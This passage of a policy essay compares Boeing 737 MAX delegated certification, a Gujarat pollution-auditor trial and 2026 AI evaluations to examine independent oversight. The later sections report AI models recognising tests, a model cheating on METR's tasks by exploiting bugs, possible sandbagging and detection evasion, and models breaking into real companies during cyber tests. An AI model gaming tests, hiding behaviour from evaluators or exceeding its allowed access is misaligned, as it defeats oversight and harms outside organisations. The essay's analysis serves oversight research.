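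Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid new training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order, so this requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million.

In December 2015, an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design that relied on one. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet FAA requirements on its behaviour near a stall. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated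 the approval and the request.

On a test flight that June, MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. An authorized representative raised concerns about this and about false sensor readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he didn't think so, but that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded there was "No real requirement violation". The representative's concerns never reached the FAA.

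After the crashes, the FAA (2021) reviewed the grounded aircraft and listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing employees acting for the agency had raised both before certification.

### Where the approval and the aircraft parted

The March 2016 redesign allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser further, but Boeing did not update the affected certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw its representatives. It also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. However, some government officials did know about the change.

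| FAA office | Its part in certifying the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office, Seattle | Its test pilots checked how the aircraft handled | In 2016, because the redesign affected tests they took part in |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw Boeing's authorized representatives | After the Indonesian crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group, Seattle | Set pilot training and agreed to remove MCAS from the manual | After the Indonesian crash |

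The government's test pilots had therefore taken part in tests of the altered aircraft, but they did not tell the other two offices. Their job was to check handling, and a flight with working sensors cannot show how an airline crew will cope when a sensor fails. An official could have correctly approved the safety documents for the earlier MCAS without knowing anything about the version that went into service. A witnessed test covers only the version and assumptions that the maker presents that day.

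The redesign produced a new version of the system, and a regulator can handle such changes by requiring the manufacturer to report each one and repeat the affected analyses. The assumption about pilots needed a separate test. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator and, without warning them, triggered MCAS with a false reading and the accompanying alarms. The 2012 result was weak evidence about pilots in general because it came from one test pilot in one exercise. But it contradicted the assumption, and a test pilot would probably react faster than an airline pilot who had never heard of the system.

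The aircraft had the same fault on another flight the day before the Indonesian crash. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Pilots could therefore overcome the fault, but the approved design relied on two of them working this out by themselves amid several other warnings. On the flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

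### What investigators found about the delegates

In June 2019 the FAA set up an outside panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. According to Bellamy (2019), its members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The panel published its findings that October in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

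The review panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work on it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots. The panel thought that FAA specialists with the full details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and apparently did not raise concerns.

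The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorized representatives, and company procedures that kept them from talking freely to the FAA. Boeing had surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX work, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

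The second figure is worrying because a representative who is afraid to report pressure is unlikely to go over a manager's head about a design fault. But a survey cannot show how many representatives gave in to pressure, or whether pressure explains any particular silence about MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, and acknowledged that not all four involved breaking a rule.

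Government employees also reported pressure. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. But the committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

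### The defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation first cite the safety record. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. That record would be hard to explain if delegation routinely let dangerous designs through.

The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it appears. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the American figure includes none of the 346 deaths, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Airliners fly for decades, so many of those in service in that period had been certified under the older system, in which representatives had closer contact with the FAA. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to the record, and it cannot show how much delegation contributed.

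The argument from cost is stronger. Replacing 1,500 representatives one for one would mean expanding the FAA's certification engineering staff from 400 to 1,900 for one manufacturer. The FAA would need fewer new staff if many representatives spend only part of their time on delegated work, but it would still have to recruit people with rare skills, most of whom work in the industry it regulates.

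The FAA could have reviewed MCAS properly without doing all the certification work on the MAX itself. MCAS was new and could move a flight control without the pilot, so it was the kind of item the agency had meant to review itself. That review, including the assumption about how pilots would respond, would have been a tiny part of the work on the aircraft. The case also supports the claim that company engineers know their product best, since Boeing's engineers spotted the weak points in 2015 and 2016. But they raised their doubts with colleagues who had a schedule to meet, and the FAA never heard them.

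### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority in 2026

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA must review the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. It must also approve each member of a company unit that acts on its behalf and assign the members advisers from FAA staff. The act makes it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with the unit members' work.

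Had these provisions applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to disclose how MCAS worked and how it could fail, and FAA staff would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the finding. But the act kept delegation, and the representatives are still on the company's payroll.

In November 2019 the FAA separately stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and matches the design approved in its type certificate. An FAA inspector checking each new MAX might have noticed that a warning of disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the fleet, which an authorized representative had known since 2017. The inspector would have had no reason to object to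 MCAS, because it was part of the approved design.

FAA officials first tried to return this power to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for returning it and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The attempt stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks on 29 September 2025, under a decision the FAA (2025) announced that month.

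The FAA (2026) reported that inspection findings were comparable whether Boeing or the agency had issued the certificates, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Alternating weeks gave a fairer comparison than three inspections, but the FAA published no figures with the announcement, and Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing their work with its own. The comparison also covered how well Boeing builds and inspects aircraft to an approved design, and faulty building or inspection was not the main failure in the MAX crashes. The FAA still makes the final decision on new designs, including the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In May 2025 it renewed for three years Boeing's wider authority to act on its behalf.

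## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Boeing chose and paid the employees who approved its work for the FAA, but the history of one aircraft cannot show how they would have behaved if someone else had paid them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar question with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They gave half of a group of factories auditors whom the factories did not choose or pay, then compared the auditors' reports in both halves with measurements by a second team.

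### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, because it thought official inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. The plants in the trial had to hire private firms to do the audits. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

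The court had added safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator was not following up on them.

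### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. During 2009 and 2010, 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
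- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

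Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, and the regulator did not receive the results.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest signs that auditors had made up readings were in the figures for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants themselves reported that 93 per cent of the plants were within the limit, with 73 per cent between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

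| Result | Plant hired its own auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay, re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over re-measurement, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | about 0.09 |

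*Results from the end of the second year, from Duflo and colleagues. The last two figures in the right-hand column come from subtracting the estimated effect of the reform.*

A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, the standard deviation for one common measure of organic waste in water was 203 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. A gap of 0.30 standard deviations can therefore be about 61 milligrams per litre, roughly twice the legal limit.

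The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though some auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Part of the original gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' may have arisen without dishonesty by the auditors. They arranged their visits in advance and the colleges did not, so a plant could have turned on its filters for the audit. But advance notice would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why an audit cost less than taking the measurements.

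Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The reform therefore probably didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms, since the same firms reported more truthfully under its terms.

### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

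About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants with assigned auditors. Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was also lower, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit was less than three percentage points higher, which could also be chance.

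Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. A few extreme readings affect the average a good deal, so capping the top 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the estimated fall, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, since the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants reacted most. When its own inspectors found a reading above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases. For readings below one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10 per cent. An accurate audit was therefore a risk mainly for plants with very high emissions. If the regulator had never shut plants down, the reform might have improved the reports without making the water cleaner.

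The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but their assumptions about the harm from pollution may not fit Gujarat. They also warned that the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a period longer than two years.

### Why the trial cannot isolate the payment

Every plant in the reformed group got every part of the reform. To measure the effect of payment alone, the researchers would have needed another group in which only the source of the money changed, while the plant still chose its auditor and nobody re-checked the readings. They had too few plants to test each part of the reform in its own group. The central fund also paid nearly twice the usual price, so the payment reform changed both who paid the auditors and how much they earned.

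The parts probably also depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can compete for work by being lenient. If somebody else chooses the auditor but the fee does not cover the measurements, the auditor has a reason to skip them. If the fee is higher but nobody re-checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money and write the same report. Re-checks alone do little to stop an auditor from attracting next year's clients with a reputation for leniency.

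There is some evidence on individual parts of the reform. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This is a comparison over time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. There were also tentative signs that, after a re-check at a plant that had hired them, auditors reported more accurately there. If that result is right, re-checking has some effect even when the client still pays the auditor.

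### More inspections by the same regulator

The economists ran a second trial with the Gujarat regulator at the same time, on government inspections of plants. The trial, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, each of these plants got one guaranteed visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. Each inspection team consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist from the regulator.

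The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think they went to the wrong plants, because they were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In the economists' simulations, inspections that officials targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on their model of how regulators and plants behave, but they measured the small effect of the extra visits directly in the trial.

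Random checks therefore seem to have worked better on auditors than on plants. Misreporting was common among auditors, and re-checking any of them could expose it. Extreme pollution was rarer, so many random inspections went to plants with little to find. But the regulator had poor information about who was polluting, and some random visits help find violators that nobody suspects.

This is a reason for governments to be wary of judging their oversight of AI tests by the number of visits officials make. An official who attends every developer-run test will spend many days on tests of minor risks, and might achieve more by concentrating on a few models and dangers that other evidence suggests are worrying, if the government has such evidence.

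### How AI evaluators get money and access

Third-party AI evaluators mostly work by agreement with the companies whose models they test. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with these companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote bills on AI auditors, said evaluators were telling her that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

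An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still have this problem. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models and free computing power, and that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

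Personal ties add to the doubts about evaluators' independence. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to an AI safety expert who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

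Large consultancies have commercial ties instead. Anthropic has chosen Accenture for an embedded assessment, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. An unwelcome finding could therefore put that other work at risk. Audit firms have the same problem when they sell other services to the companies they audit.

The developer also decides how much time the evaluator gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up getting four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10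 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and set their extent.

### Editorial control and pooled payment

Evaluators reply that the right terms can protect their independence. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signers also suggested giving several groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If several groups test the same model, a group that leaves out a bad finding risks having another group publish it.

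Some evaluators already publish their full reports on their own websites, and this editorial control has visible value. SecureBio told readers how little time it had received, which an evaluator under OpenAI's control might have left out. But publishing the complaint did not get SecureBio more time, and editorial control cannot stop evaluators from softening their own words to keep a developer's goodwill. Auditors in Gujarat filed reports with the regulator under their own names, and many still reported findings that suited the plant.

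AI evaluators who publish their reports are exposed to criticism from other experts, whereas a Gujarat audit went to the plant and a regulator who barely read it. METR's disclosures also let readers judge its conflicts of interest. The reported ties are reasons for caution, but neither NPR nor Curi presents evidence that an evaluator falsified a result.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, which Anthropic has also endorsed. She compares the present system to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. A pool would bring AI closer to the Gujarat reform, but if developers could still choose their evaluators, the pool would leave out a part of the reform that Duflo and colleagues thought essential. It also wouldn't help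 METR, which depends on developers for access rather than for payment. In Gujarat the regulator ordered the plants to use the assigned auditors, and an AI scheme would need a similar power or a binding promise from developers.

### From smoke stacks to AI models

The Gujarat result about incentives probably applies fairly well to AI evaluators. Like the auditors, they have to think about whether the company will hire them again, and there are far fewer frontier developers than factories, so losing one as a client matters more. Random assignment is harder to copy. Most certified firms in Gujarat could measure waste water at most textile plants, but a biology specialist cannot simply take over a test of hacking. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an evaluator surely would with a frontier developer.

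The re-check is the part of the experiment that applies least to AI. It worked because two teams could measure the same chimney by the same method and get readings in the same unit, which a regulator could compare with a legal limit. If their readings often differed by a lot, the auditor was probably at fault. AI testing has no agreed method of this kind. The token limit alone can change a model's score, so two honest teams could get different results because they set up the test differently. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing whole systems, or several AI agents together, adds more sources of variation.

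A second team could repeat an AI test with the same model version, harness and token limit. This would catch an invented score if the team made enough attempts, but any weakness in the test plan would affect both results. Alternatively, the second team could elicit the model's abilities in its own way. If it got the model to complete an attack that the first team had reported it couldn't complete, this would be strong evidence that the first result was too low. A lower score would show much less, because the second team might have done a worse job. A bonus for agreement, like the one in Gujarat, would therefore reward two teams for making the same undemanding choices. Paying for well-documented abilities that the other team missed might work better, though it would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

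Unannounced visits are also less useful for AI, because a model may recognise a test from the task itself.

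## AI tests that ran as specified and still misled

An honest official can accurately certify that a test ran as specified even when its result is misleading, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found more awareness of testing in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. A test can also mislead because of its harness, scoring rule, tasks or set-up. Each of these caused problems in a prominent AI test in 2026, and there is no evidence that the testers in any of the four cases meant to deceive anyone.

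### A correct run and a valid result

Testers run a test correctly if they follow the written plan. The test is valid if its result supports the conclusion people draw from it. California's laboratory tested the Volkswagens correctly, but the low readings were not valid evidence about pollution on the road.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it scored badly on tests of dangerous skills. The testers must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm and elicited everything it can do. The test tasks must also be good stand-ins for the dangerous activity. A failed task is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous activity without being able to do the task, because otherwise the model might reach the same end by another route.

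Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, because testers can work out what a human attacker would try. They see no way to justify them yet for a model that acts on its own, since it might deliberately do badly in the test or find routes that people would miss. They also say their list is incomplete, and it does not mention the scoring rule or the test's isolation from the outside world, both of which turned out to matter in 2026.

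### One model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game, can affect that score. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but the harness can affect a test of hacking in the same way.

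ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent on the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

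The headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

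*Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize.*

The difference was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The standard harness cost more than the adapter, about $26,000 against $17,000 at maximum effort, so saving money doesn't explain the lower scores.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the score puzzled its staff, since Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. They looked at its attempts and saw that it dwelt on every move and made little progress. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI gains from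 higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

A witness could have certified either of Astra's scores. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The adapter better shows what Astra can do for someone who uses OpenAI's own features. A regulator worried about a dangerous skill would need to know that, since an attacker could use those features too. If a regulator had set a danger threshold at 80 per cent, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra crossed it.

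OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9 per cent figure and described the benchmark as saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including its own, then widely compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. A certificate that left out the harness would make the same mistake likely.

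### One set of runs and three scores

In June 2026, METR estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The same runs gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted cheating (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and recording how often it completes each one. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon measures human working time, not how long the model runs, so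 the model may finish much sooner.

METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
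| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

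Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether the model can do the work properly. But it may understate the model's skill, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as success probably overstates how useful the model is to an employer, but a regulator worried about models getting round controls should care whether they can find such shortcuts. The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, but at 270 hours it would have looked far ahead.

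If the written plan had specified METR's usual rule, a witness would have certified a result of 11.3 hours, and the certificate would have been accurate. METR showed how uncertain that result was by recalculating it under the other rules. This took no new runs, but somebody first had to find the cheating in the records, and any cheating that METR missed would still have counted as success. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating may depend partly on the test.

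Although its own measurement had failed, METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the published text. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

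METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model cheated much less, it might have become more honest or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that an ordinary test before release cannot distinguish these two explanations, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

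### Coding problems that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source software project. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden automated tests. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes forecasting this kind of ability, so errors in the benchmark could affect judgements about safety.

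In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the problems were holding the score down. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

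The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for example, required a function name that did not appear in the description, so a correct fix without that name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

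OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent is a share of those problems, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500. If all 82 had been impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would have scored at most 83.6 per cent, barely above the best model's score at the time. Flaws in the test may therefore explain part of the apparent slowdown in progress.

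OpenAI also found that memorised answers had raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers often train models on the same software projects. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed, from three companies, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A model that has memorised the answer can meet requirements that the description omits. The total score does not show how much the faulty tests lowered it or memorisation raised it.

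A witness would have seen the software reject the model's code, as the plan required. To discover that the code was correct, the witness would have had to study the description, the code and the hidden tests together. OpenAI had already commissioned that kind of review in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500, yet at least 82 of those chosen were faulty. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could focus on the problems that o3 had repeatedly failed.

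A developer that has just found such faults in one benchmark can still miss them in another. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, while admitting that it was imperfect. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious problems in about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### Real companies inside a simulated exercise

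Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, builds and helps run capture-the-flag exercises for several AI developers. The targets are fictional companies, and the models were not supposed to have internet access. In some of the 2026 tests they did, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the systems of real organisations.

| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
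|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review of old tests, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 18 September |
| Meta | No date in its statement | Irregular told Meta | 5 August |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. The company began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company noticed for about three months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

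Meta's case became public within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. Irregular said it was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter whether Meta had adequate containment and could detect unusual behaviour as it happened.

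According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported its case. Google's reasoning, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, was that its safety measures had worked because Gemini stopped each time it realised that a target was real. Stopping counts in the model's favour, but the test had still exposed three outside companies to an attack, and other developers using Irregular had reason to want to know. By then Anthropic had reported a fourth incident of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

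Strictly speaking, these tests did not run as specified, because the plan said there was no internet access and there was. A witness who certified that the developer had followed the plan would have been wrong, unlike in the other three cases. Checking the connection was therefore part of a witness's job, and Anthropic says careful checks beforehand and live monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

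Hiring an outside tester did not prevent the mistake. Because several developers used the same one, a similar fault affected all three.

### What a skilled witness could have noticed

Defenders of witnessing can reply that a government would send experts, who would look for faults in the test as well as confirm that the procedure was followed. An expert's chance of finding the fault would have varied greatly across these cases.

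| Fault | What an expert could see during the run | What it took to establish the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harness discards reasoning | Slow, confused play, and the settings if the expert asked for them | Runs on a second harness |
| Result depends on the scoring rule | Cheating, if the expert read the model's work closely | Recalculation under other rules |
| Tests reject correct code | A failed answer | 64 attempts per problem, then a review by at least six engineers |
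| Internet connection left open | The open connection, by testing it or reading the network logs | A check before the run; in practice, Anthropic's later review |

The reply is convincing for the internet connection, which a competent official could have tested in minutes during any run. Watching for alarming behaviour would have worked much less well. An official who watched 100 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had less than a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one of the six break-ins. But in all four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, so anyone reading the reasoning during the run could have stopped the test.

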